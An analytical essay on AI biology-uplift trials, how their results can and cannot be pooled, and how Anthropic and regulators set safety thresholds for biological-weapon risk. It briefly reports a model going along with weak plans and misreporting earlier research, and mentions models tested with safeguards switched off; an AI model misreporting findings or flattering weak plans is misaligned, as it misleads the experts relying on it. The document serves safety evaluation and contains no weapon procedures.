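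Anthropic has run several trials of its own AI models. In an early one, it gave people up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who had Claude without its safeguards scored somewhat higher than those with basic internet resources, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Participants in later trials had doctorates in biology. In 2025, those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task as those with the internet alone. Anthropic (2026) also reports better performance on a virology task with Claude Mythos Preview. In a separate trial, PhD graduates had to construct a catastrophic scenario, and every plan had critical shortcomings.

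*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) describes a much smaller study, also of graduate-trained biologists. They had one hour to predict the consequences of releasing a theoretical kind of bacterium. The study took place shortly before a report made the bacterium's dangers public. The ten biologists with Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 28.5 points out of 100, and the two with only web search averaged 43.5. Copies of the same Claude model graded the answers.

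The two oldest trials, by OpenAI and RAND, date from 2024. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that OpenAI found at most a mild, non-significant improvement from GPT-4, and that RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

| Trial | Participants | AI model | Safeguards | Comparison | Outcome | Result |
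|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several mid-2025 models | On | Internet | Accuracy on screen | Odds ratio 4.16 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Several mid-2025 models | Classifiers off | Internet | Success at laboratory tasks | Risk ratio 1.42 |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | Not stated | Internet | Success at a laboratory task | 3 of 5 against 1 of 5 |
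| Anthropic, acquisition plans | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude | Off | Basic internet | Graded plan | Somewhat higher with AI |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Biology PhDs | Claude Mythos Preview | Off | Tools available in 2023 | Graded protocol; graded scenario | Better protocols; no scenario without critical flaws |
| Esvelt | 12 trained biologists | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Not stated | Web search | Graded prediction | 28.5 against 43.5 |
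| OpenAI | 50 experts, 50 students | GPT-4 | Off for experts, on for students | Internet | Graded answers | Small gains, not significant |
| RAND | 36 people of mixed experience | Two models | On | Internet | Viability of attack plan | No significant difference |

Even the comparison groups differ. Most of the trials measure what AI adds to the internet, while the Mythos Preview trials measure what it adds to the tools of 2023. Some results are also hard to establish. The May 2026 review gives the control group in the Mythos Preview virology trial a mean score of 0.37, but *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, gives 0.27. The AI group scored 0.64, which is 1.7 or 2.4 times the control group's score, depending on the source. An analyst would have to resolve this discrepancy before using the trial.

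### Pooling the two best-known results

Nothing in the formulas prevents an analyst from combining the on-screen result of 4.16 with the laboratory estimate of 1.42 (credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). The calculation goes as follows:

1. The logarithms of the two ratios are 1.43 and 0.35.
2. Dividing the width of each interval on the log scale by 3.92 gives standard errors of 0.24 and 0.32.
3. The squared gap between the results is 1.16. Subtracting the two squared standard errors, 0.16 in total, and halving the rest gives a tau squared of 0.50, so tau is about 0.7.
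4. With that tau, the on-screen study gets 52% of the weight and the laboratory trial 48%. The average is 0.91, which converts back to a ratio of about 2.5.
5. The standard error of the average is 0.54. The normal interval runs from 0.9 to 7.1, and the HKSJ interval, which allows for how poorly two results determine tau, runs from 0.003 to about 2,300.

The usual prediction interval doesn't exist here, because its formula uses k − 2 degrees of freedom and two studies leave none.

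The first step also wrongly treats the 4.16 as a risk ratio like the 1.42. It is an odds ratio, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as "more accurate". Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so the risk ratio was roughly 3.6. Using that figure lowers tau to 0.6 and the average to 2.3, and the HKSJ interval then runs from 0.007 to about 840.

### Why the average means nothing

The two results are on the same scale but measure different things. Risk ratios have no units, so they look comparable whether the event is a correct answer to a difficult question or a successful laboratory procedure after weeks of attempts. But the average of the two, 2.3, is not the uplift for either task, and there is no intermediate task that it could describe.

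The average also depends on how many studies of each kind researchers happen to run. With the same two results, an equally weighted average of nine on-screen studies and one laboratory trial would be 3.3. With nine laboratory trials and one on-screen study, it would be 1.6. The difference would come entirely from the researchers' choice of projects, since AI would be equally helpful in both cases.

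The right way to combine two results depends on the question. Someone assessing a real danger might want to multiply the two ratios instead of averaging them, because a project may require planning and then laboratory work, and AI may multiply the chance of success at each stage. That would give 3.6 × 1.42, or about 5.1, which is more than twice the average. This figure isn't right either, since the participants in the laboratory trial did their own planning, so the calculation counts AI's help with planning twice.

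### Does AI help less in the laboratory?

Many readers have compared the same two studies and concluded that uplift is large for work on a computer and smaller in the laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) concludes from them that the cognitive obstacles to dangerous biology are breaking down faster than the physical ones. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates from such different studies "should not be compared directly", but they also say the contrast suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis.

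The gap between the two results is unlikely to be luck. On the risk-ratio scale it is about 2.4 standard errors, which chance would produce about one time in 70. But the studies differ in much more than the setting:

| | On-screen study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Mid-2025, mainly from three companies | Mid-2025, from the same three companies |
| Safeguards | On | Classifiers off |
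| Participants | 10 people from non-scientific fields, 47 who could program | Mostly undergraduates, half of them in biological sciences |
| Time | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Eight weeks |
| Success without AI | About 5% | 7% to 78%, depending on the task |

The AI models are too similar to explain much of the gap, and the safeguards should have had the opposite effect. Time is a more likely explanation. Over eight weeks, people without AI can watch videos, fail and try again, so they may eventually find what they would have learned from AI on the first day.

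Different success rates without AI could also produce a gap. In the laboratory trial, 55% of the internet group succeeded in growing cells, so the risk ratio for that task could not have exceeded 1.8 even if everyone with AI had succeeded. For the warm-up, the limit was 1.3. In the on-screen study, where the success rate without AI was 5%, the ratio could have reached 20.

The other trials don't fit the claim well. RAND, OpenAI and Esvelt tested people at a computer and found little or no uplift, while the Los Alamos pilot took place in a laboratory and had a risk ratio of 3. The age of the AI model would explain these results at least as well, since those three on-screen trials used models from 2024 or earlier. A permutation test couldn't settle the question because there are too few trials. Two of the nine publications are laboratory trials, and there are 36 ways to pick two from nine,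 so the smallest possible p-value is 2/36, or 0.056. Even that would require the laboratory trials to have the two smallest effects, and they don't.

"On a screen" is a very broad category too. Within the study by Zhang and colleagues, uplift ranged from none to more than fivefold:

| Tasks | Score with internet | Score with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
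| Questions about human pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| One of three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |

For the long virology task, the researchers gave all participants the key scientific paper but did not give it to the AI models. They suspect that this removed most of AI's advantage, because nobody had to search for the information. This is plausible, though some AI models also refused to help with the task. If the researchers are right, how much AI helps depends on whether people lack information that it can supply, and this could vary as much among laboratory tasks as between laboratory and desk tasks.

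### What still supports the laboratory claim

The usual explanation for smaller uplift in the laboratory is that the work depends on tacit knowledge. This fits the laboratory trial, whose participants preferred YouTube. It also fits early work for the Los Alamos pilot, in which a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no such button.

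However, a practical barrier that affects everyone equally reduces the absolute benefit of AI without changing the risk ratio. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a workable plan from 10% to 36%, and 40% of people with a workable plan can carry it out, whether or not they have AI. Overall success then rises from 4% to 14.4%. The gain is about 10 percentage points instead of 26, but the ratio is still 3.6. The ratio would be lower if the people who needed AI for planning were also worse at lab work, or if AI had not improved planning much.

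Evidence from the laboratory trial suggests that weak planning was part of the problem, because the same people using the same AI models also struggled to choose materials at a computer. Hong and colleagues found that people with AI submitted their first requests sooner but, by the lenient original scoring, asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as the internet group. Rodriguez and colleagues, who picked this step because they expected AI to be particularly useful there, recounted the AI group's results more strictly. Of the 60 people in that group who requested anything, 33 used the right materials in their last attempt.

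It is still reasonable to think that AI currently helps less with physical work, because a text conversation can't show someone how a procedure should feel. But Jia and colleagues, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, think that people overrate this barrier. The trials can't settle the disagreement. A better trial would randomise access to AI separately for planning and for practical work, giving four groups. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend dividing a procedure into independent segments, so that someone who fails one can still attempt the next. A trial with both features would show where AI helps, even if few people finished the whole procedure.

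### Do experts gain more than students?

People also often say that AI helps experts more than students or novices. The main evidence is OpenAI's 2024 trial, which scored answers on a ten-point scale. AI raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students.

These differences are too small for a trial of that size to establish. If scores had a standard deviation of 2 points in each of four groups of 25, the difference between the two gains in accuracy would have a standard error of 0.8, which is larger than the observed difference of 0.63. A more basic flaw is that OpenAI gave the experts, whom it had vetted, a research version of GPT-4 that would answer risky questions, while the students had the public version. The students may have gained less only because their version refused to help.

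Comparing separate trials suggests the opposite. The novices in the on-screen study improved about 3.6-fold, the biologists with doctorates in Anthropic's 2025 trial about twofold, and the biologists in Esvelt's trial not at all. This comparison is no better as evidence, because the three trials used different AI models and tasks. "Expert" also covers very different people. A biologist with a doctorate in plant genetics might count as an expert in one trial and be nearly a beginner at the virology in another.

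The answer also depends on how one measures a gain. On the virology questions, novices scored 5.1% without AI and virologists about 22%. If AI added 20 percentage points to both, the novices' scores would rise almost fivefold and the virologists' would nearly double. If success required a score of 40%, only the virologists would reach it. One could truthfully report that novices gained more, that both groups gained equally, or that only virologists benefited.

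Expertise could plausibly affect how much AI helps. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The researchers expect specialists to gain mostly speed and breadth, since specialists already have the basic competence.

Esvelt, who had helped write the report on the theoretical bacterium, questioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet himself. The model's summary scored 80 points, compared with an average of 28.5 for the ten biologists using the same model, even though he stopped after 15 minutes and they had an hour. Most of them accepted the model's early, mistaken claim that the bacterium could not grow, while he kept asking it to reconsider and give examples. But he was one person who already knew the answer, and he acknowledges that his questions may have contained hints. The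 ten biologists were trained scientists too, so general expertise was not enough, and his knowledge of this particular danger probably made the difference.

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview gives the claim some further support. Anthropic reports that experts who tested the model could consistently produce largely feasible scenarios, unlike the PhD graduates in its trial, and describes the model as a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities". But the experts were not part of a randomised comparison, and they might have produced feasible scenarios without AI.

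Expertise could also make AI help less useful. In the on-screen study, novices who deferred more to the AI tended to do better, and on most task sets the best AI model working alone beat the novices who were using AI. If an AI model is right more often than its user, a confident expert may overrule correct answers. But an expert is also better able to catch wrong ones. Which effect is larger probably depends on how reliable the AI model is, so it could change from one generation of models to the next.

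The laboratory trial's test of previous biology experience was inconclusive, and it provides little evidence about experts because nearly all participants were beginners. A fair test would give experts and novices the same tasks, with and without the same AI model, and report the success rates of all four groups.

### Grouping trials by question

Analysts who decide against an average can still combine evidence in other ways. The simplest is to sort the trials by the question they asked and answer each question separately:

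| Question | Trials | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|
| Can novices answer more difficult biology questions with AI? | Zhang and colleagues | Yes, by a wide margin, though ten people did most of the task sets |
| Can novices complete more laboratory work? | Hong and colleagues; Romero-Severson and colleagues | Perhaps; the results fit anything from no benefit to more than double |
| Do people write better attack plans? | RAND; OpenAI; Anthropic | Little sign of it in the 2024 trials, some improvement with a later model |
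| Do trained biologists write better virology protocols? | Anthropic, 2025; Anthropic, 2026 | Yes, with both results from one company |
| Do trained biologists recognise an unfamiliar danger? | Esvelt | Not with a late-2024 model, in a very small study |

Pooling makes more sense within a group. The two laboratory studies both measured whether beginners completed practical work, and both compared AI with the internet. Their results differ by less than chance would usually produce, so the estimate of tau is zero. The pooled risk ratio is 1.5, with a normal interval from 0.8 to 2.8. The pilot gets only 10% of the weight, so the pooled result is nearly the same as the larger trial's.

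The drawback of grouping is that each answer depends on only one to three trials. The analyst also has to draw the boundaries. A single group for all written work would combine exam questions with attack plans, which again pools dissimilar tasks.

### Counting directions

A sign test counts how many results favour AI and ignores the size of each effect. Among the nine publications, seven have results that favour AI and one, by Esvelt, goes the other way. RAND's result is mixed, because one AI model slightly lowered scores and the other slightly raised them, so it doesn't count towards either side. If AI made no difference, each result would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least as lopsided as seven to one would be 0.07.

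The choice of what to count can change this p-value a lot:

| Counting rule | For AI | Against AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One result per publication | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| OpenAI's experts and students count separately | 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| The laboratory trial's registered main outcome replaces its pooled estimate | 6 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Only one of Anthropic's three publications counts | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |

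Each rule is defensible, so an analyst should choose one before looking at the results. A sign test is useful when trials report outcomes that can't be converted to a common scale. But it gives the ten-person pilot as much weight as the 153-person trial and counts a tiny benefit the same as a fivefold one.

Counting statistically significant results would be worse. Most of these trials were too small to detect a moderate effect, so many could easily produce non-significant results even if AI helped in every one.

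### Combining p-values

Fisher's method combines p-values from tests of the same general hypothesis. The analyst adds up the logarithms of the p-values, multiplies the sum by −2 and compares the answer with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom per trial. The trials can measure different outcomes, since the calculation uses only their p-values.

Three studies of novices have usable figures. Their one-sided p-values are roughly 0.000000003 for the on-screen study, 0.76 for the laboratory trial's main outcome and 0.26 for the Los Alamos pilot. The combined p-value is about one in seven million. This rejects only the hypothesis that AI helped in none of the three studies, so it isn't overwhelming evidence that AI helps novices with biology in general. Without the on-screen study, the combined p-value is 0.52.

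Fisher's method can therefore make one strong result look like agreement among the trials. It also doesn't estimate how much AI helps or where, which a safety team would need to know.

### Structured narrative review

In a structured narrative review, the reviewer describes every trial under the same headings and explains how much weight each one deserves. Ideally, the reviewer decides in advance which features will give a trial more weight, such as random assignment, a registered outcome or a current AI model. The reviewer can also consider facts that no formula includes, such as the experts who helped participants when they got stuck at Los Alamos or the different versions of GPT-4 in OpenAI's trial.

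Two careful reviewers can write narrative reviews of the same trials and reach different conclusions. One might trust the laboratory trial most because it is large and realistic, while another might discount it because it tested outdated AI models. Written rules make such disagreements visible but don't resolve them. A narrative review organised by question is still the best choice for this collection, because the differences between the trials matter more than any pooled number.

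Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should describe in detail how people use AI instead of seeking statistical significance. They are right that ten participants can't support a hypothesis test, and their red-button observation is more informative than their success rates. But description alone can't show whether people would have done as well without AI, so larger trials still need a comparison group and enough participants.

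### Trials that developers don't report

None of these methods can include unpublished trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed one reported trial for Anthropic and none for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. It evidently did not count OpenAI's 2024 trial, perhaps because that trial tested an older AI model. According to the May 2026 review, Meta has mentioned a trial with novices but has not published the results.

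Three of the nine publications come from Anthropic, so the evidence about trained biologists is largely about Claude and comes from trials that Anthropic designed. Companies that report no results don't affect the average, and they attract less scrutiny than a company that publishes.

Companies can also be selective about which trials they report. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic lists one uplift trial in virology. For Opus 4.6, it lists one in creative biology and one on virology protocols, and for Mythos Preview it describes one on catastrophic scenarios. Outsiders can't tell whether a company dropped a trial before or after it saw the results, though changing the tests can be sensible because old ones become too easy. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator thezvi complained that Google, and in several places Anthropic, described tests without giving the results.

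Companies may have good reasons to keep details of dangerous tasks secret, but publishing the number of participants, the comparison group and the size of the effect rarely reveals anything dangerous. A few unpublished trials could change the overall result. If two had found that people did slightly worse with AI, the sign test's split of seven to one would become seven to three, and its p-value would rise from 0.07 to 0.34. Companies could largely prevent this problem by publicly registering each trial before it starts and later reporting at least the direction and size of its result.

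## Safety thresholds: from a few studies to a decision

Anthropic publishes more about its biology trials than its competitors do, so its decisions are the easiest to trace to their evidence. It makes these decisions under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework it first released in September 2023.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards before a verdict

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. The main additions were classifiers that monitor conversations and block dangerous biology content, and better security against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines the threshold for these protections as "the ability to significantly assist" people with basic science backgrounds in obtaining, producing or using CBRN weapons. The definition contains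 no number, so Anthropic has to decide how much help is significant.

The closest evidence to a measurement of uplift came from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) reports that plans written with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as plans written with the internet alone. If individual scores had a standard deviation of half their group's average, two groups of nine people would give a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 4.0 for this ratio. A trial that small could not show whether the true ratio was above 2 or above 3.

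Anthropic also had evidence from other tests. Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any AI model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, improved less, and Anthropic kept the older protections for it.

Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Opus 4 because it "could not rule out the need" for them, although it had not concluded that the model was over the threshold. As *Activating ASL3 protections* explains, Anthropic's policy also required stronger safeguards when the company had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. Anthropic was still studying the question and might return to the older protections, but its explanation set no deadline for an answer.

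In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), Ho and Berg raised the more basic question of whether such tests measure the danger at all. A graded plan is at best a proxy for that danger. The rule can't fix a poor proxy, but it at least prevents a company from treating an inconclusive trial as reassurance.

### Claude Opus 5.5: a verdict by comparison

The policy changed before the next decision. According to *Section 2*, the version adopted in February 2026 put less weight on thresholds that tests could rule in or out, and more on an overall judgement of risk. Anthropic lists three further versions between late April and early July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the recent changes. Verdicts from different months may therefore not be comparable, even if the tests are the same.

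The policy now has two thresholds for biology and chemistry. An AI model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

On 22 September 2026, Anthropic announced that it would treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the testing report released with the model, says this was because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which had come out three weeks earlier, and shared several of its disqualifying weaknesses.

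The case for Opus 5.5 therefore depends on the evidence about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports five automated tests, each with a benchmark for "notable" capability:

| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Benchmark | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average | Yes |
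| Designing DNA that evades screening | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 | No |
| Designing RNA and predicting its function | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | 75th percentile | Yes |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | Better than a standard protein model | The protein model's score | Yes |

Mythos 5.1 reached four of the five benchmarks, so the case that it had not reached CB-2 rested mostly on the findings of people who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely had new ideas, went along with weak plans until challenged, and sometimes misreported what earlier research had found. It also gave overconfident estimates, which only an expert would be likely to catch.

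These observations are specific and believable, but few people made them. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. Two of the three chemistry experts considered the help comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, which corresponds to a 3, and the third gave it a 0. The average is 2, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to 6.3, which is wider than the whole scale. No expert gave a 4, but if nine experts took part, that result would still be compatible with up to 28% of all such experts giving one.

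A tabletop exercise gave partly contrary evidence. Two teams with plant-disease specialists and three with general microbiologists spent 16 hours using the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop pathogen. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely overcame their lack of expertise. The exercise can't show how much the model contributed, because no team worked without it. With only five teams, a permutation test would give a p-value of 0.20 even if both specialist teams had outscored every general team.

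Anthropic acknowledges some uncertainty because the red-teamers used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 without its safety training, which the company suspects had somewhat worse weaknesses than the final one. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agree that the model probably does not reach CB-2. But they point out that the verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, and that Anthropic disclosed no outside check of it. They also estimate that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources in the RNA task, so that test may understate what the model can do.

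Anthropic made an overall judgement about CB-2 from the weaknesses it saw, without requiring either proof of danger or a wide margin below the threshold. It was more cautious about safeguards, and restricts Opus 5.5 in biology more than it would for CB-1 alone. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but the formal verdict is less informative because the safeguards no longer depend on it.

### Claude Mythos 5.2: how high is too high?

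In November 2026, Anthropic judged that its next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main biology results. Teams again had 16 hours for a planning exercise, this time on viruses that infect bacteria. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the team with the highest-rated plan had expertise in these viruses. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging what was new or important.

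One result did change a lot. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5 seven weeks earlier. If 16 hours is two working days, the model made teams about 7.5 times as fast, up from 4.2 times. These figures rest on graders' guesses, and different teams may have submitted work of different difficulty. But this is the only result here that resembles uplift, and nothing indicates whether a speedup of 10 or 20 times would have changed the verdict.

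Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but makes the same complaint, asking what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold. He describes the process as collecting a lot of data and then going by feel. He expects a step change at some point, when somebody finds a way around the models' usual failures, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

His doubt is well founded. Anthropic reports that better prompts and tools already reduce some of the weaknesses it considers disqualifying, and users can keep improving both after release. Repeatedly comparing new models with recent ones can also hide how much small gains accumulate. Mythos 5.1 was only modestly better than Mythos 5, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and Mythos 5.2 was another modest improvement. If three successive gains were 15% each, the total gain would be 52%. The starting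 point was also uncertain. Anthropic called its June verdict on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", according to a copy of the system card titled *Claude Fable 5*.

### What the law requires as evidence

Companies choose these methods largely for themselves. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, both regulate how companies assess catastrophic risks, but they ask for different evidence:

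| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties start at $500 million in annual revenue | Companies that sign it, for AI models that pose systemic risk (the AI Act presumes this above 10²⁵ operations) |
| Thresholds | The company defines its own | The company defines its own, but they must be measurable |
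| Tests | The law names none | State-of-the-art evaluations; uplift studies are one option among several |
| Probability of harm | No estimate needed | An estimate in numbers or words |
| Uncertainty | No specific rule | A safety margin, including for tests that understate an AI model's abilities |
| Outside evaluators | The company discloses how far it used them | Companies must use them, with exceptions |
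| Who sees the results | The public, in summary | The EU's AI Office |

SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An AI model could contribute to such an incident by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. But a company could meet the law's evidence requirements with benchmark scores alone if its published framework allows this. The law requires companies to follow their frameworks and forbids materially false statements about the risk, but a company can revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

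The EU code puts more of the burden on companies to prove safety, because they should go ahead only after finding the risks acceptable with a margin to spare. Under the code, tests should also have internal validity (they measure what they should), external validity (the results hold outside the test) and reproducibility. An exercise with five teams would probably not meet these standards. Neither text sets a minimum number of participants, or a level of uplift or probability at which a company has to act.

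### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Decision theory provides a simple way to choose that probability. A company can make two mistakes. A false alarm means adding safeguards to an AI model that doesn't need them. The resulting loss, C_false, includes blocked research and lost customers. A miss means leaving safeguards off a model that does need them. The resulting loss, C_miss, is the harm the safeguards would have prevented minus the losses they would have caused.

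Let p be the probability that the true uplift is above the cut-off. The expected loss is p × C_miss without safeguards and (1 − p) × C_false with them. Safeguards are the better choice when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, for example, the company should act once p exceeds 1/10.

The pooled estimate from the biology laboratory trial, a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, can supply a value for p. Suppose that the cut-off is a doubling of the success rate:

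1. Assume that the uncertainty is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve.
2. The logarithms of 0.74 and 2.62 are −0.30 and 0.96. Their midpoint is 0.33, which converts back to a ratio of 1.39, close to the published 1.42.
3. The distance between them is 1.26. Dividing it by 3.92 gives a standard deviation of 0.32.
4. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, which is 1.12 standard deviations above the midpoint. The chance of a value at least that high is about 13%.
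5. The odds against crossing are 87 to 13, or about 6.7 to 1. So safeguards pay if a miss costs more than about seven times as much as a false alarm.

Centring the curve on 1.42 instead raises the chance to 14% and lowers the ratio to about six.

Using the usual 95% standard implies a judgement about how much worse one kind of error is than the other. A company that adds safeguards only when it is 95% sure that the uplift is above the cut-off treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. One that adds them unless it is 95% sure that the uplift is below the cut-off treats a miss as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. These are the strict versions of "shown to be dangerous" and "not shown to be safe". If both companies read the same trial and conclude that there is a 13% probability that the uplift is above the cut-off, only the second would add safeguards.

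We can roughly estimate the costs in dollars. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues thought that a very damaging human-caused outbreak in 2028 would be half a percentage point more likely if AI made beginners five times as successful. If such an outbreak caused $1 trillion in damage, the added risk would amount to an expected loss of $5 billion. If a miss cost that much and p were 13%, safeguards would be worth having as long as a false alarm cost less than about $750 million. But attackers could turn to other companies' AI models, so one company's safeguards might prevent only a tenth of the loss, which would lower the limit to about $75 million. The expected loss would presumably also be smaller if AI only doubled beginners' success.

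### How far the answer moves

The choice of cut-off matters most. With the same distribution, the results are:

| Cut-off for uplift | Chance of exceeding it | Safeguards pay if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 1.4 times a false alarm |
| 2 | 13% | 7 times |
| 2.5 | 3.5% | 28 times |
| 3 | 0.9% | 115 times |

A company that describes its threshold only as "significant" help could choose any of these rows after seeing the result. The last row is the least reliable, because it depends on the far tail of a curve that nobody has checked. A distribution with slightly fatter tails could easily triple the 0.9%.

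Any single cut-off is artificial too. An AI model with an uplift of 1.9 is nearly as dangerous as one with an uplift of 2.1, but only the second counts as a miss under the rule. A company could instead estimate the harm at every level of uplift and average over the distribution. That would be more accurate, but it requires many more guesses about harm and is harder for outsiders to check.

The next table keeps the cut-off at 2 and changes the other assumptions:

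| Assumption | Central estimate | Chance of exceeding 2 | Safeguards pay if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled estimate, as above | 1.39 | 13% | 7 times a false alarm |
| Registered main outcome only | 0.79 | 6% | 14 times |
| Sceptical prior, centred on no effect | 1.26 | 4.5% | 21 times |
| Forecasters' prior, centred on 2.25 | 1.60 | 21% | 4 times |
| New AI model, equally helpful on average | 1.39 | 21% | 4 times |
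| New AI model, 1.25 times the uplift | 1.74 | 33% | 2 times |
| New AI model, 1.5 times the uplift | 2.09 | 55% | 0.8 times |

(Both priors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale. They treat the pooled estimate as new data, although it already includes a weak prior.)

Safeguards are justified if a miss is sufficiently worse than a false alarm, and switching between the two reasonable priors changes that threshold about fivefold. If somebody thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the choice of prior doesn't matter, because every row supports safeguards. If they think it is ten times as bad, the decision depends on the prior, and the company should admit that the trial didn't settle it.

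The fifth row assumes that a new AI model is on average no more helpful than the ones in the trial, but that its true uplift could differ from theirs in either direction, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. That extra uncertainty alone raises the chance that its uplift exceeds the cut-off from 13% to 21%. When the central estimate is below the cut-off, more uncertainty usually raises this chance. Knowing little about the new model is therefore a reason for safeguards under this rule, as long as the cut-off stays the same.

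The last two rows assume that newer AI models are better. The trial used models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are much more capable in general. Nobody has repeated the trial with the newer models, so the factors of 1.25 and 1.5 are illustrative, though neither is extreme. With a factor of 1.5, safeguards would be justified even if a false alarm were slightly worse than a miss.

### When a spurious moderator sets policy

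A spurious moderator can do more harm in a safety policy than in a journal article, because people may act on it for years. Suppose that a meta-regression fits too many features to too few studies and wrongly finds that smaller AI models give a third less uplift. For those models, the estimated chance that uplift exceeds 2 falls from 13% to 0.9%. A company that considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm would then protect the larger models and exempt the whole class of smaller ones. If size makes no difference, each exemption has an expected harm nearly twice that of a false alarm. The overfitted equation for AI persuasion could have led people to make the same kind of mistake and exempt Claude from persuasion tests.

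A mistaken exemption also tends to go uncorrected, because companies stop testing the exempted models and so collect no evidence that could reveal the mistake. Anthropic reserves the right to skip uplift trials for AI models that don't advance the frontier, because it considers a trial unlikely to change the assessment. That saves money and is probably right in most cases. But it assumes that general capability predicts how much a model helps with biology, which is itself a claim about a moderator. Occasional trials with weaker models would test that assumption.

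The second kind of harm comes from putting a legal cut-off in the wrong place. The most common criterion is the computing power used in training, which is attractive because regulators can measure it before anybody tests the model. In a June proposal for a US law, Anthropic (2026) suggests covering AI models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations whose developers also exceed certain levels of AI revenue or research spending. This computing threshold is a tenth of the one in SB 53. Anthropic warns that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and says that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make sense.

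The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give an idea of how far off a cut-off based on computing power could be. Two releases of GPT-4o with different post-training differed in persuasiveness by as much as the gain associated with a 160-fold increase in computing power, yet the cut-off would have treated them as identical. Biology may be different, but nobody has enough trials to show that it is. Computing power is still useful for deciding which AI models to test, as long as a low figure isn't taken as proof of safety.

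### The case for precaution, and its price

The main argument for precaution is that the available trials would usually fail to detect a real danger. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the laboratory trial would have had a nearly two-in-three chance of finding no significant effect. Trials also take months or years, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 within about ten weeks.

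The burden of proof also affects which studies companies choose to run. If safeguards require proof of danger, a company that wants to avoid them has a reason to run small trials, which rarely prove anything. The same company has a reason to run large trials if it must prove safety to avoid safeguards. This seems to me the best argument for the rule Anthropic applied in 2025, and it holds even for people who think the danger is small.

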